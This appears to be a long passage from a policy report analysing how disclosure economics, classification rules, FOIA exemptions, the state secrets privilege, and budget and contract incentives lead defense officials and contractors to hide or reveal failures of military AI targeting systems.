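| Chance p that a program holds releasable evidence | Threshold t | Share of all programs that are silent | Share of silent programs that are withholding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |

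Because quality is uniformly distributed, t is also the share of programs with evidence that withhold it. This share rises from about a quarter to about a half as p falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Silence also becomes a weaker sign of concealment as p falls. About two in three silent programs are withholding evidence when p is 0.9, and about one in twenty when p is 0.1. The threshold never exceeds 0.5, because a program that is better than average does not want to be judged average.

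Secrecy has the same effect as a low p. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that having no evidence is mathematically the same as having evidence with an infinite disclosure cost. Outsiders can't distinguish an office that says it may not disclose evidence from one that has none. Even an entirely justified classification rule can therefore shield programs that would have stayed silent without it.

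How well secrecy hides bad programs depends on which results are kept secret. Bertomeu and colleagues allow for a version of the model in which the chance of holding releasable evidence varies with quality. In that version, the threshold t depends only on how often secrecy silences programs above it. If a department classified every result below 0.3 but let all the better programs publish, t would fall to 0.15, the average of the classified programs, and the audience could infer that any silent program was bad. If it classified good and bad results alike, the audience could not tell which silent programs were bad. So a department that releases videos of successful trials and classifies the unsuccessful ones should fool nobody, provided that its audience follows the reasoning.

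A program can also publish some of its history and drop the rest. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) considers a sender, such as a fund manager, with a trading record whose start date the audience does not know. The sender can cut off a bad early stretch and present the remainder as the whole record. An AI program could do this by counting errors only from its latest model version, and few outsiders would know how many versions came before. Restarting the count can also be innocent, because old results may be a poor guide to a new model. Anduril's reply that the Army's memo was an outdated snapshot might be an example.

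### When publishing costs something

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia added the assumption that publishing evidence does the publisher some harm. A defense program might lose staff time to a security review, give a rival program an argument to use against it, or help an enemy. Suppose that every program has evidence, that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that publishing causes a loss equivalent to 0.1 in quality. Programs below a threshold t stay silent, and their average quality is t/2. A program exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so t − 0.1 = t/2, which gives t = 0.2. The worst fifth of programs therefore stay silent. In this example the threshold is always twice the loss from publishing, and once that loss reaches 0.5, no program gains by publishing.

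Publishing costs and missing evidence reinforce each other in discouraging disclosure. Bertomeu and colleagues combine them in one equation. If a program has a 50% chance of having evidence and publishing costs 0.1, the quality threshold for disclosure is 0.52, compared with 0.41 when publishing is free. With that cost, even a program of slightly above-average quality may keep quiet.

In their own model, the cost of disclosure varies from one sender to another, and only the sender knows it. A committee is in much the same position when an official says that a test result is too sensitive to release, because it cannot tell whether releasing the result would help an enemy or embarrass a general. When costs are generally low or quality is very uncertain, more doubt about the cost makes disclosure less likely.

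Varying disclosure costs can also explain why some bad news comes out voluntarily. Bertomeu and colleagues applied their model to company managers' earnings forecasts and found many that contained bad news. Classical models with one fixed cost rule these out, because only good news would be worth disclosing. For some senders the cost may even be negative, because silence would bring a penalty. A program office that expects a leak is in this position, since it will look worse if a newspaper reports the failure first.

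Unraveling can also occur when disclosure has drawbacks for a program. If a few programs have failed catastrophically, outsiders may suspect that a moderately faulty program that stays silent is one of them, and its office may accept serious drawbacks to show that it isn't. This could matter for AI targeting, where the worst failures kill large numbers of people, so an office whose model only confuses trucks would have a reason to disclose that.

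Disclosure also depends on how the audience interprets silence. In one example from Bertomeu and colleagues, publishing has a fixed cost, and a third of firms come from a weak group and two-thirds from a strong one. Three outcomes are self-consistent, meaning that the market's valuation of silent firms turns out to be correct. In one, the market values a silent firm at about 2.9, so most strong firms pay to publish and the silent firms are mostly weak. In another, it values a silent firm at about 5.8, so hardly any firms publish. The same programs under the same conditions could therefore disclose or stay silent, depending on how the committee interprets silence. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the outcome with the least disclosure is the most plausible, because every silent firm gains if it can persuade the market to value silent firms more highly.

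### When it pays not to test

Evidence often exists only if an official decides to run a trial, keep a log or count the errors, and disclosure rules affect that decision. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite 1984, published in a journal in 1985) models a seller who chooses between a test that fully reveals quality and no test. A rule that makes sellers publish every result can lead to fewer tests.

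The earlier case, in which the committee thinks half of all programs hold evidence, shows why. Without a duty to publish, a program that has not tested gets the committee's estimate for silence, 0.414. A program that tests can publish a good score and hide a bad one, so it gets an estimate of 0.586 on average. Testing therefore raises the expected estimate by 0.172, and an office will test if doing so costs less than that gain is worth to it.

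Now suppose that the law requires offices to publish every test result, and that they obey. Silence then means that no test took place, so the committee has no reason for suspicion and treats a silent program as average, at 0.5. A program that tests and publishes also gets 0.5 on average. The office gains nothing by testing, so any expense or dislike of risk is enough to deter it, leaving no results to publish.

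Economists disagree about whether mandatory or voluntary disclosure does more good. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) accept that mandatory disclosure is better once firms have the information, because consumers can use it. But they argue that firms learn more about their products' risks when they are allowed to withhold bad results, so voluntary disclosure may leave society better off. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concluded that sellers should have to disclose, because being free to withhold information gives them too strong an incentive to investigate. Some of that effort only helps them get a better price. Such wasted effort is less of a concern with weapons, since engineers can use test results to repair faults before anyone is hurt.

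The best disclosure rule also depends on what the seller knows at the outset. Earlier research found that a duty to disclose gives the best outcome when seller and buyer start out equally well informed. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that the duty no longer gives the best outcome if the seller knows more than the buyer before investigating, and that voluntary disclosure works better under some conditions. Defense is closer to the second case because contractors usually know more about their models than program offices do.

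The Senate bill on AI contractors leaves room for deliberate ignorance, because a company that never investigates does not start the seven-day clock for reporting. But contractors and program offices also have reasons to look for faults. A contractor that hopes to sell the next version needs to know what is wrong with the current one, and an office that skips a test may find out about a fault in combat.

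An office that has to test can still choose an easy test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that when sellers choose the test and decide whether to disclose the result, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate. A higher standard for passing could give buyers more information. For an AI model, "passed its acceptance trial" does not show whether the model was right 71 percent of the time or 99 percent, or whether the trial included civilian vehicles such as buses.

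### How people read silence in the laboratory

Unraveling works only if people assume the worst about what they are not told, and many don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or send nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, senders should reveal every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should assume the number is 1 whenever the sender sends nothing.

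Senders revealed favorable numbers but withheld unfavorable ones, and many receivers were not skeptical enough when a sender disclosed nothing. Senders predicted receivers' behavior accurately on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to those predictions. Receivers made these mistakes when they did not get repeated feedback, which legislators and reporters following a secret program usually don't get either.

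Later experiments found the same gullibility. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. A computer chose a red or a yellow urn, each containing balls marked A, B, C or D. The red urn held mostly good letters and the yellow urn mostly bad ones. The sender knew the color, saw some balls drawn from the urn, and decided which to show the receiver. The receiver then judged how likely it was that the urn was red, and the sender earned more when the receiver was more confident that it was red.

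Senders who had one ball and could show or hide it showed it 66 percent of the time. Senders with three balls showed 63 percent of them. The theory predicts at least 78 percent with one ball and at least 73 percent with three, and up to 100 percent in both cases if senders also show balls with the worst letter, which they have no reason to either show or hide. Receivers were too optimistic in every version of the game.

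Selective disclosure turned out to be a bigger problem than hiding evidence. In other versions, the sender saw 10 or 50 balls and could show only one or three. Senders showed nearly as many balls as they were allowed, but chose the ones with the best letters. In theory, if a sender draws one ball and shows it, the correlation between the true color and the receiver's guess is 0.48. If the sender picks one ball out of fifty, the correlation falls to 0.05, so the receiver learns almost nothing about the urn. Actual senders were somewhat more informative than the theory predicts, because a minority refused to show flattering balls when the truth was unflattering.

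A duty to publish looks weak on its own. Farina and colleagues conclude that forcing senders to fill every available slot with evidence achieves little when they have plenty to choose from. A contractor that runs fifty trials and shows a committee the best one has met such a requirement. The committee would also need to know how many trials the contractor ran and who chose the one it saw.

Students playing for about $30 are an imperfect stand-in for congressional staff, who have more experience and more at stake. But the students in the urn game had the advantage of knowing how many balls the sender had seen and learning the truth at the end of every round. People outside a defense program seldom know how many tests it ran, and may wait years to find out whether an official who stayed silent was hiding anything.

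### How well the models fit defense

A contractor reporting to its program office is the closest defense equivalent of Grossman's seller. The office knows which tests took place and may have engineers who can repeat them. Its staff can hold the necessary clearances, so p is high. As the only customer, it can also demand the results rather than infer them from the contractor's silence, if its contract gives it access to the data. Theory predicts the most candor between the contractor and the program office, less between the office and Congress, and the least between the office and the public.

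Having a single buyer also has a drawback. In Grossman's model, customers will pay a little more for each improvement in quality, but a defense department often must either fund a program or cancel it. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) notes earlier findings that such all-or-nothing choices can prevent full unraveling. Suppose the department funds any program that it expects to score at least 0.4. If every office keeps quiet, the expected score is 0.5 and every program is funded, including the worst. Even the best program gains nothing by publishing, so unraveling never starts. With a threshold of 0.6, no program would be funded if all kept quiet, and the good ones would have a reason to disclose. Generous budgets may therefore discourage disclosure by lowering the threshold for funding.

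Evidence about an AI model is also harder to check than a count of apples. Grossman distinguishes the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, from a promise that the diamond will make its buyer happy. An accuracy score falls between the two because it depends on which images the testers chose, and outsiders rarely have those images. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) points out that unraveling breaks down when evidence is only partly verifiable, since a good sender may be unable to distinguish itself from a bad one.

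When nobody can check a quality directly, Grossman's alternative is a warranty against visible breakdowns. A carmaker that cannot prove its cars are well built can promise to pay when one stops running. Warranties work less well for targeting software, because a wrong label may leave no trace if the sergeant deletes it. Even after a disaster, the parties can dispute what failed, as Palantir's response to the Minab findings shows.

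All these models assume an audience that wants the truth and discounts anything it doubts. A program office that has promised to field a system by a certain date may prefer not to hear of a fault, in which case the contractor loses nothing by staying silent. The office becomes the sender when it reports to Congress, and it has its own reasons for keeping quiet. It also cannot be sure how Congress would respond to bad news, since one member may want to fund a repair and another to cancel the program. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) argues that a cautious sender who does not know what the audience wants may do best to say nothing.

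The British Tornado case comes close to meeting Grossman's conditions. Britain knew that it had lost an aircraft and could investigate for itself, so American officials had little to gain from silence, and they conceded the likely cause within about a day. Everyone knows that there is an investigation report on Minab. If unraveling occurred, outsiders would assume the worst, and the Pentagon would publish the report unless it was about as bad as they assumed. The Pentagon's long silence is consistent with a very damaging report, but it could also mean that publishing would do serious harm for other reasons, or that officials lose little when their critics think badly of them. Nobody outside knows that there is anything to publish about the mislabeled buses, so no committee asks why nothing has been published.

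## How does secrecy keep failures from the public, and when is it justified?

Suppose the sergeant reports the mislabeled buses instead of deleting the labels, and a journalist later hears about the report. Half a dozen American laws and rules could stop the journalist from reading it. Each has a legitimate purpose, but an official can also use most of them to hide a failure.

### Classification

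The first officer to handle the report will probably consult a classification guide, which lists the facts about a program that are secret. A small number of designated officials make the original decisions about what goes into these guides. Everyone else with a clearance makes derivative decisions, marking any new document that contains the same facts. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, the government counted 58,501 original decisions in 2017 and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 for each original. One line in a guide that classifies a model's error rates could therefore make every failure report from the program secret, even if nobody who handles the reports wants to hide anything.

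President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set the rules that still govern classification. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a small office in the National Archives that supervises the classification system, named it as the governing order in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), and ISOO still lists it as the order it reports on. Congress has left classification almost entirely to presidents, so a president could rewrite the rules without a vote in Congress.

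Under the order, an official may classify information only if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security in a way the official can identify or describe. The information must also fall into one of eight categories. The bus report easily fits two of them, weapons systems and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. If there is significant doubt, the official should not classify the information. Secrecy normally lasts ten years, though an official can choose an earlier date or event to end it, or extend it to 25 years.

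Section 1.7 prohibits classifying information, or keeping it classified, in order to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency."

The ban depends on motive. A colonel who classifies the bus report because an enemy could use the detail about roof racks obeys the order, even if the colonel is also glad to keep the report out of the newspapers. Proving a violation would require showing what the colonel was thinking, which is hard because a report on a weapon nearly always contains something an enemy might want. The order's rule on marking is more practical. Officials must show which portions of a document are classified, so classifying the paragraph on roof racks does not justify hiding the paragraph that records the repair.

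### Who can enforce the ban

Anyone with authorized access to the report can challenge its classification. The agency must offer an impartial review and protect the challenger from retribution. The challenger can then appeal to a panel of senior officials from the Pentagon, other departments and the National Archives. In fiscal year 2024 the panel received one such appeal, from someone at the National Security Agency. The panel upheld the agency's decision but told it to mark more precisely which portions were secret. Few of the millions of people with clearances seem to take an objection that far, although agencies may settle some challenges earlier.

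ISOO's director can also require an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the order. The agency can appeal to the president, and the information stays classified during the appeal. Agency heads can punish an offender with anything from a reprimand to dismissal, and must remove the classification authority of anyone who shows reckless disregard for the standards.

All of these enforcers work in the executive branch, where the president makes the final decision. The ban may therefore work fairly well when a major hides a mistake from a general, but poorly when a secretary of defense hides one with the president's approval. The order gives outsiders no right to sue over a violation, so they can bring the matter before a judge only by requesting the document under the Freedom of Information Act and suing if the agency refuses.

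### Special access programs and controlled information

If the drone belongs to a special access program, a person needs more than a Top Secret clearance to read the report. The secretary of defense can create such a program when the threat to certain information is exceptional and the normal rules seem too weak to protect it. Under the order, officials must keep the number of programs to a minimum and the number of people in each reasonably small. For the most sensitive programs, an agency head can allow only ISOO's director to have access, rather than the office's staff. A separate law requires the Pentagon to report on special access programs to the defense committees of Congress, but lets the secretary limit the most sensitive details to each committee's chair and senior minority member.

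If the guide does not make the report secret, the report may still be controlled unclassified information, which covers material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires officials to protect. Technical data about weapons often qualifies. Far more people can apply this marking than can make an original classification decision, and they do not have to describe any damage to national security. The Pentagon's rules forbid using the marking to hide mistakes, much as the order does for classification. Officials cannot lawfully refuse a records request because of the marking alone, but it can keep them from releasing a document that nobody has requested.

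### Records requests and trade secrets

A journalist can file a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The first exemption covers properly classified information. A judge can read the document in private to decide whether the classification is proper, but judges usually defer to the agency's account of the danger of releasing it. Another covers information that other statutes protect, and one of those statutes lets the Pentagon withhold technical data subject to export controls. The exemption for internal deliberations may cover a draft investigation report.

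Under the executive order, an agency can classify a document after someone requests it, provided that a senior official takes part and the document meets the usual standards. If the existence of a record is itself secret, the agency may also refuse to say whether it has the record, which would keep the journalist from learning whether anyone wrote down what happened to the buses.

Another exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made it easier to use by ruling that a company need not show that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. Broadly, information qualifies if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government on the understanding that it would stay private. A contractor could argue that this covers its training data, its test method and perhaps its error rates. A federal employee who reveals a trade secret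 without authorization can face prosecution, so a cautious official will ask the contractor before releasing anything. The contractor has a fair claim to protect a method it spent years developing, but a much weaker claim to protect the fact that its product failed.

Contractors also have a new reason to be careful about what they tell Congress. On November 20, 2026, President Trump ordered federal contractors and subcontractors to consult the administration about congressional inquiries, coordinate their responses and withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. According to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding to Congress* (2026), a company that disobeys could lose its contracts and future federal work. The White House says the order protects executive privileges from congressional overreach. An error log is not obviously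 a privileged communication, but a company that depends on the Pentagon may withhold one rather than risk its contracts.

### The crash behind the state secrets privilege

If someone sues over a failure, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. The privilege took its modern form after an Air Force B-29 bomber crashed near Waycross, Georgia, in October 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment. Three civilian engineers were among the dead, and their widows sued and asked for the accident report and surviving crew members' statements. The Air Force refused to show the report even to the judge. He then treated the Air Force's negligence as established and awarded damages, and an appeals court upheld his decision.

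In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed those rulings six to three without reading the report. The justices relied largely on statements from the Air Force's secretary and top lawyer, according to Inside the Air Force (2003). They thought the widows needed the report less because the government had offered to let the widows' lawyers question the surviving crew. The widows settled for $170,000, about $50,000 less than the lower courts had awarded.

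The Air Force declassified the report in 1996, according to the ABA Journal. In 2000 a daughter of one of the engineers found it. The Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened* recounts that she had grown up without knowing about the lawsuit. The report described a fire in one engine, probably caused by breaks in an exhaust part, and the accidental shutdown of another engine. Failure to follow technical orders might have made the fire worse, according to the encyclopedia article *1948 Georgia USAF Boeing B 29 crash*. The records mentioned "secret electronic gear" but gave no details, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press noted.

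The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud. They lost in *Herring v. US* (Third Circuit, 2005) because they could not show that the Air Force had lied under oath. The judges found an "obviously reasonable" way to read the Air Force's statements as true, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2005). The records might have revealed something about the plane's mission and the equipment on board, both secret in 1948.

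That ruling settles whether the Air Force committed fraud, but not whether it needed to withhold the whole report. The part about the exhaust did not need protection, even if the mission did. According to FAS, the legal scholar Louis Fisher argues that the justices could have had the report examined privately to see whether the secrecy was justified. A judge who read it could have released the pages on the engines and withheld any reference to the equipment.

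The Reporters Committee counts at least 900 cases since then in which the state secrets privilege has come up, including a lawsuit over missile-defense tests. Relatives of people killed by a faulty targeting model would need its logs and test results, and the government could claim that these are secret much more plausibly than it could for an exhaust part. Many such suits would fail before the government needed to invoke the privilege, because other rules block most claims arising from combat.

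### How much does the government classify needlessly?

Officials and their critics agree that the government classifies too much information, but nobody knows how much of it is classified unnecessarily. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) stopped publishing government-wide counts after 2017 because the agencies' data were so poor. The earlier counts recorded how many classification decisions officials made but didn't measure how many were wrong.

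The best-known estimates of overclassification are impressions. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classification decisions were excessive. More recently, ISOO inspected 161 classified documents and found errors in 34 percent of them. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so this figure is not a rate of overclassification, though people sometimes cite numbers like it as one. Four of the five agencies inspected also mainly used other agencies' secrets and created few of their own.

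The appeals panel's record is better evidence, because its members judge whether material should stay secret. In fiscal year 2024, the panel reviewed 33 documents that agencies had refused to declassify in full. It released 20 completely and six in part, and kept seven secret. But people choose which refusals to appeal, and some of the documents were old, including a set about Laos in 1961. The panel's decisions suggest that agencies often keep secrets for too long, but they are weak evidence of whether a fault report from last month should stay secret.

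The appeals process is also slow. The panel had about 1,200 appeals waiting. During the year it decided 14, closed another 44 without a decision and received 34 new ones, so the backlog fell by 24. At that rate, clearing it would take about 50 years, and the target-recognition model will be out of use by then.

The Pentagon itself concedes much of the problem. An Air Force notice in August 2026 listed frequent overclassification and high error rates among the faults of the present system. The Public Interest Declassification Board advises the president and Congress, and its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a panel at which the board discussed how chronic overclassification slows intelligence sharing. None of this evidence separates AI failures from other secrets. It makes claims that information must stay secret less persuasive in general, but it does not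 show that any particular claim is false.

### What could an enemy do with a failure report?

The security argument for hiding AI failures is strong, and in some ways stronger than it is for older equipment. A cracked exhaust part affects one aircraft, or perhaps one batch, but every copy of a model has the same learned weights, so a trick that fools one drone will probably fool every drone running that version. An enemy who knew about the roof racks could build decoys, and one who learned what makes the model fail to detect a real launcher could hide its launchers from the whole fleet.

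Repairs take time because engineers have to collect new images, retrain the model, check that they have not introduced a worse fault, and get the new version to units that may have poor connections. Even replacing the model may not be enough. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one neural network often fooled others trained separately, so a published weakness in one contractor's model could help an enemy attack another's. Officials who are unsure whether to publish may also think it safer to wait, since they can still release the information later but cannot take it back.

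A software fault from before modern AI shows why it matters who receives the details of a failure. In 1991 the clocks in Patriot batteries drifted further the longer the computers ran, so the radar began looking for incoming missiles in the wrong place. The Army learned of the problem from Israeli data on February 11. Ten days later it warned its crews about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. On February 25 a battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that had been running for more than 100 hours failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers the day before the corrected software arrived.

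Publishing the fault on February 11 could have encouraged Iraq to fire at batteries that had been running for days. But the crews needed to know how many hours was too long, because they could reset the clock by restarting the computer. Congress's audit agency published a full explanation in 1992, when it was no longer much use to an enemy.

The security argument for secrecy is strongest for what triggers an unrepaired fault and weaker for most other facts in a failure report.

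| Fact about a failure | Likely use to an enemy | Use to legislators and the public |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | High until every unit has the repair | Low, if testers and engineers have the details |
| Error rates by weather, terrain or type of target | Often considerable, since they show when and where to act | Moderate |
| That a failure occurred | Usually small, unless the program or its use is secret | High |
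| Overall error rate | Usually small | High |
| Whether engineers have repaired it | Small after the repair; larger if the enemy knows the trigger | High |

The categories overlap somewhat. A report that "the model mistook eleven of fourteen buses for launchers" discloses a failure, but it would also suggest to an enemy that buses make good decoys. Writing "civilian vehicles" instead of "buses" avoids this. An overall error rate could embolden an enemy that had feared the system, although it would be rash to plan an attack around an average.

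An adversary can also piece together something sensitive from separate declassified items. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes this as an "aggregate" effect. The executive order allows officials to classify a compilation for this reason. This risk could justify withholding a detailed table of every failure by place and date, but it is a poor reason to withhold a yearly total for the whole department.

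An enemy may also have the information already. Anyone can study a commercial chatbot for faults, so hiding a general-purpose model's known weaknesses protects less than hiding those of a model trained on secret images, unless the military version differs greatly from the commercial one. After a strike, the people on the ground know what the weapon hit. In such cases, secrecy may hide a failure from the attacker's public for longer than it hides it from the enemy.

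The order's usual ten years of secrecy also poorly suits software that the Pentagon may replace within months. An official could instead tie declassification to an event, as the order allows, so that the trigger becomes public once the last unit has stopped using the faulty model. Before that, the official would have to check that the replacement did not inherit the fault.

### How secrecy blinds insiders

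A person with a clearance may read classified information only if they need it for an official task, and someone in the executive branch decides whether they do. This requirement limits the damage a single spy can do, but it can also keep anyone from noticing that two programs have the same fault.

Suppose the drone's contractor built its model on a publicly available image model, and a second contractor used the same one for a missile in a special access program. If the missile's engineers find the roof-rack problem first, they may be unable to warn the drone team, and the drone team cannot ask because it doesn't know the other program exists. The Army then has to discover the same fault twice, perhaps the second time in combat.

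The legal scholar Sullivan makes a broader version of this point in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*. According to Daily Planet's summary, civilian AI faces public scrutiny and lawsuits when it fails, while classification and the state secrets privilege shield military AI from both. The summary's conclusion that errors become nearly impossible to correct goes too far, since the Army's technology staff found serious weaknesses in its command network without outside help. But such corrections depend on an insider with the access and will to make them.

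Secrecy can keep companies that supply general-purpose models from seeing how their models behave. On a commercial service, a developer can look for patterns in user complaints and, within its privacy rules, in the model's outputs, but on a classified network the government controls those records. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was in this position in June 2026, when he could not say what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, only that a human makes the final decision.

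Anthropic's statement that it does not know is convenient for a company whose product may have contributed to a disaster, but it is also what one would expect given how classified networks operate. Claude reached those networks through a partnership with Palantir, so both Palantir and the government stood between Anthropic and the people using its model. Finding the cause of an error may require both Anthropic's knowledge of how Claude fails elsewhere and the military's knowledge of what Claude did in the war.

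The Pentagon has good reason not to show a software company its target lists. It could still describe an error to the company without naming the target, or let a few cleared employees examine the logs. OpenAI said in early 2026 that its agreement with the Pentagon would keep cleared OpenAI staff involved. They could help repair a fault but could not tell the public about it.

### Letting AI decide what is secret

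The Pentagon now plans to use AI in classification. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that a small trial of an Air Force system, the Automated Classification Management Environment, begin within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. In his memo, Feinberg blamed current procedures for incorrect classifications and delays in releasing critical information. The Pentagon did not immediately tell Lawrence which AI models it would use.

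A good system could flag when two guides have different rules for the same kind of error rate, or when an officer has marked a whole report secret because of one paragraph. It could also count decisions, which nobody has done reliably since 2017. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, told Lawrence that automation might reduce mislabeling but might also spread mistakes faster.

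Which way the system errs will depend on what it learns from. If its developers train it on past decisions, it will learn the overclassification in them. Later feedback may make this worse. An enemy may exploit a secret that the system wrongly marks as public, and someone will face an inquiry, while the people who would complain about a harmless failure report being marked secret never see it. Developers who respond only to the complaints they receive will make the system steadily more cautious, unless someone regularly checks a sample of what it has withheld.

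Software also can't easily apply the ban on classifying information to hide embarrassment, because the ban depends on an official's motive. An official might even deflect questions about motive by saying that the software assigned the marking.

### Fewer reporters in the building

Half of the known cases became public through insiders' contact with journalists, and the Pentagon has made such contact harder. In October 2025 it required reporters with building passes to acknowledge new rules. These allowed it to treat reporters as security risks for soliciting information that officials had not approved for release, even if the information was unclassified. Most major news organizations refused and handed in their passes.

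A later rule required escorts for New York Times journalists inside the Pentagon. Escorts can keep reporters from wandering into secure areas, which is a reasonable aim, but they can also see which officials a reporter talks to. An official with doubts about a program may therefore decide not to talk. A judge ruled that the escort rule probably violates the constitutional protection of the press, according to Scripps News' *Court deals blow to Trump administration in Pentagon press fight* (2026).

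The restrictions did not stop reporting on the biggest story, the Minab strike. Nearly everything the public knows about its causes came from unnamed officials after most of the large news organizations had given up their passes. Reporters with good sources can still phone them, and a strike that kills schoolchildren gives officials a strong reason to answer. Someone might mention in a corridor that a model mislabeled buses in an exercise, but an error like that is much less likely to prompt a call.

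## How do contracts, budgets and reputations reward silence or candor?

Secrecy rules let officials keep a failure secret, and budgets, careers and contracts often give them a reason to. But somebody in or around a program usually wants the failure known, because some parties may profit when others lose money from it.

| Party | What a known failure can cost | What disclosure can bring |
|---|---|---|
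| Program manager | Next year's money, the schedule, a promotion | Leverage over the contractor; cover if something worse happens |
| Commander | A tool the unit likes; doubts about the unit's training | A repair before the unit has to fight |
| Contractor | The next order; the price of the repair | A cheaper repair; some trust |
| Investor | Part of the firm's value | A warning before putting in more money |
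| Legislator | Jobs at a local plant | Credit for oversight; money for other programs |
| Rival firm | Little, unless its product has the same fault | A chance at the contract |
| Rival service | Retaliation against its own programs | A larger share of the budget |
| Political leader | Embarrassment over a policy they promoted | Grounds for ending a predecessor's program |

### Why buyers and sellers both stay quiet

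The program manager and the contractor are on opposite sides of a contract, but both are harmed if the program loses its funding, so both have a reason to withhold bad news. The Navy's A-12, a secret stealth attack plane, illustrates the risk. In April 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the program was going well. Weeks later the contractors, McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics, told the Navy that they would miss the first-flight date and exceed the agreed price.

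Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer, found that the manager of the A-12 attack plane program had cost data pointing to serious trouble but passed on optimistic estimates. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney canceled the plane in January 1991, and the Navy disciplined three officers. Beach thought the pressure to be optimistic was not unique to the Navy and would cause similar failures again. The A-12's problems were weight, cost and delay, but a program office can understate an AI model's error rate in the same way.

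AI programs are especially exposed to budget decisions. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*, a think-tank paper from about 2023, describes a slow budget process in which one organization usually pays to develop a system and another pays to operate it. Even a program that its users love may struggle to get permanent funding. Its manager has to persuade the operating organization to set money aside well in advance, and that organization can back out at the first sign of trouble.

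The targeting system used at Minab grew out of Project Maven. A former official put Maven's research budget at $257 million a year and its team of data labelers at 400 people. But much of its data came from deserts in Africa and the Middle East, and CSIS notes that Maven would need more work to perform as well elsewhere. A manager who is honest about this with a command in the Pacific is telling a possible customer that the product isn't ready.

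A defense program can lose money when a trial reveals problems, as the Army's augmented-reality headset program did. The Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion in 2018, according to *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). In a 2022 trial, many soldiers complained of headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Congress then refused the $400 million the Army wanted for buying headsets and let it spend $40 million on an improved version. The contract later went to Anduril. Congress responded sensibly to a bad product, but other managers could see that an honest trial had cost the program nine-tenths of its purchase money.

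Short tours of duty add to the temptation. In 2008 Congress's audit agency found that managers of 39 major programs had stayed about 17 months on average, less than half as long as Pentagon policy prescribed. Suppose a hidden fault has a 3 percent chance of coming to light each month. It would have a 40 percent chance of emerging within 17 months and a 97 percent chance within ten years. A manager with eight months left would have almost a four-in-five chance of leaving before anyone found it.

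Turnover can also encourage candor, because new managers have no stake in what their predecessors promised. The best time for them to report an inherited fault is their first month, when nobody can blame them for it, but by the second year others will hold them responsible.

Faults are also harder to admit once the Pentagon has committed to a product. It started producing F-35 fighters years before it finished testing them, which Frank Kendall, its acting head of acquisition, called "acquisition malpractice" in 2012. When officials approved full-rate production in 2024, Lockheed Martin had already delivered more than 900 aircraft. Every newly discovered fault raised the question of who would pay to repair the existing planes.

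A department can become committed to software through training, habit and budgets, even without a production line. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029, almost three times what it had budgeted in 2024, Toh and Ayoub report. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official described a rule that staff may not bring in a piece of work without having run it through AI at least once. The official wanted people to learn a new skill and conceded that the tool isn't perfect. A junior analyst in that office might still hesitate to report that the tool keeps citing sources that don't exist.

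### What contractors and investors risk

How much a contractor loses by admitting a fault depends partly on who pays for the repair. Under a cost-reimbursement contract the government pays, so the contractor can afford to admit faults and may even earn more. Under a fixed-price contract the contractor pays, which gives it reason to find faults early, but also to argue that those found late aren't faults. Bonuses could change these incentives, but in 2005 Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon had paid an estimated $8 billion in award fees with little regard to results.

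The law makes knowing concealment risky. A contractor that knowingly bills the government for defective work can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. A court can reduce this to twice the losses if the company reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it and cooperates. The statute is harder to enforce when a contract never specified how accurate a model had to be, because the government has trouble showing that a claim was false.

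For young firms, future orders matter more than current ones. In June 2025 investors valued Anduril at $30.5 billion, about 30 times its 2024 revenue. Most of that value rested on contracts the company had not yet won, so a publicized failure like its drone-boat trouble could cost its owners far more than the boats. Existing shareholders gain from silence until the next fundraising round, when prospective investors want to see the test records. Large AI developers depend less on defense and also have commercial customers to worry about.

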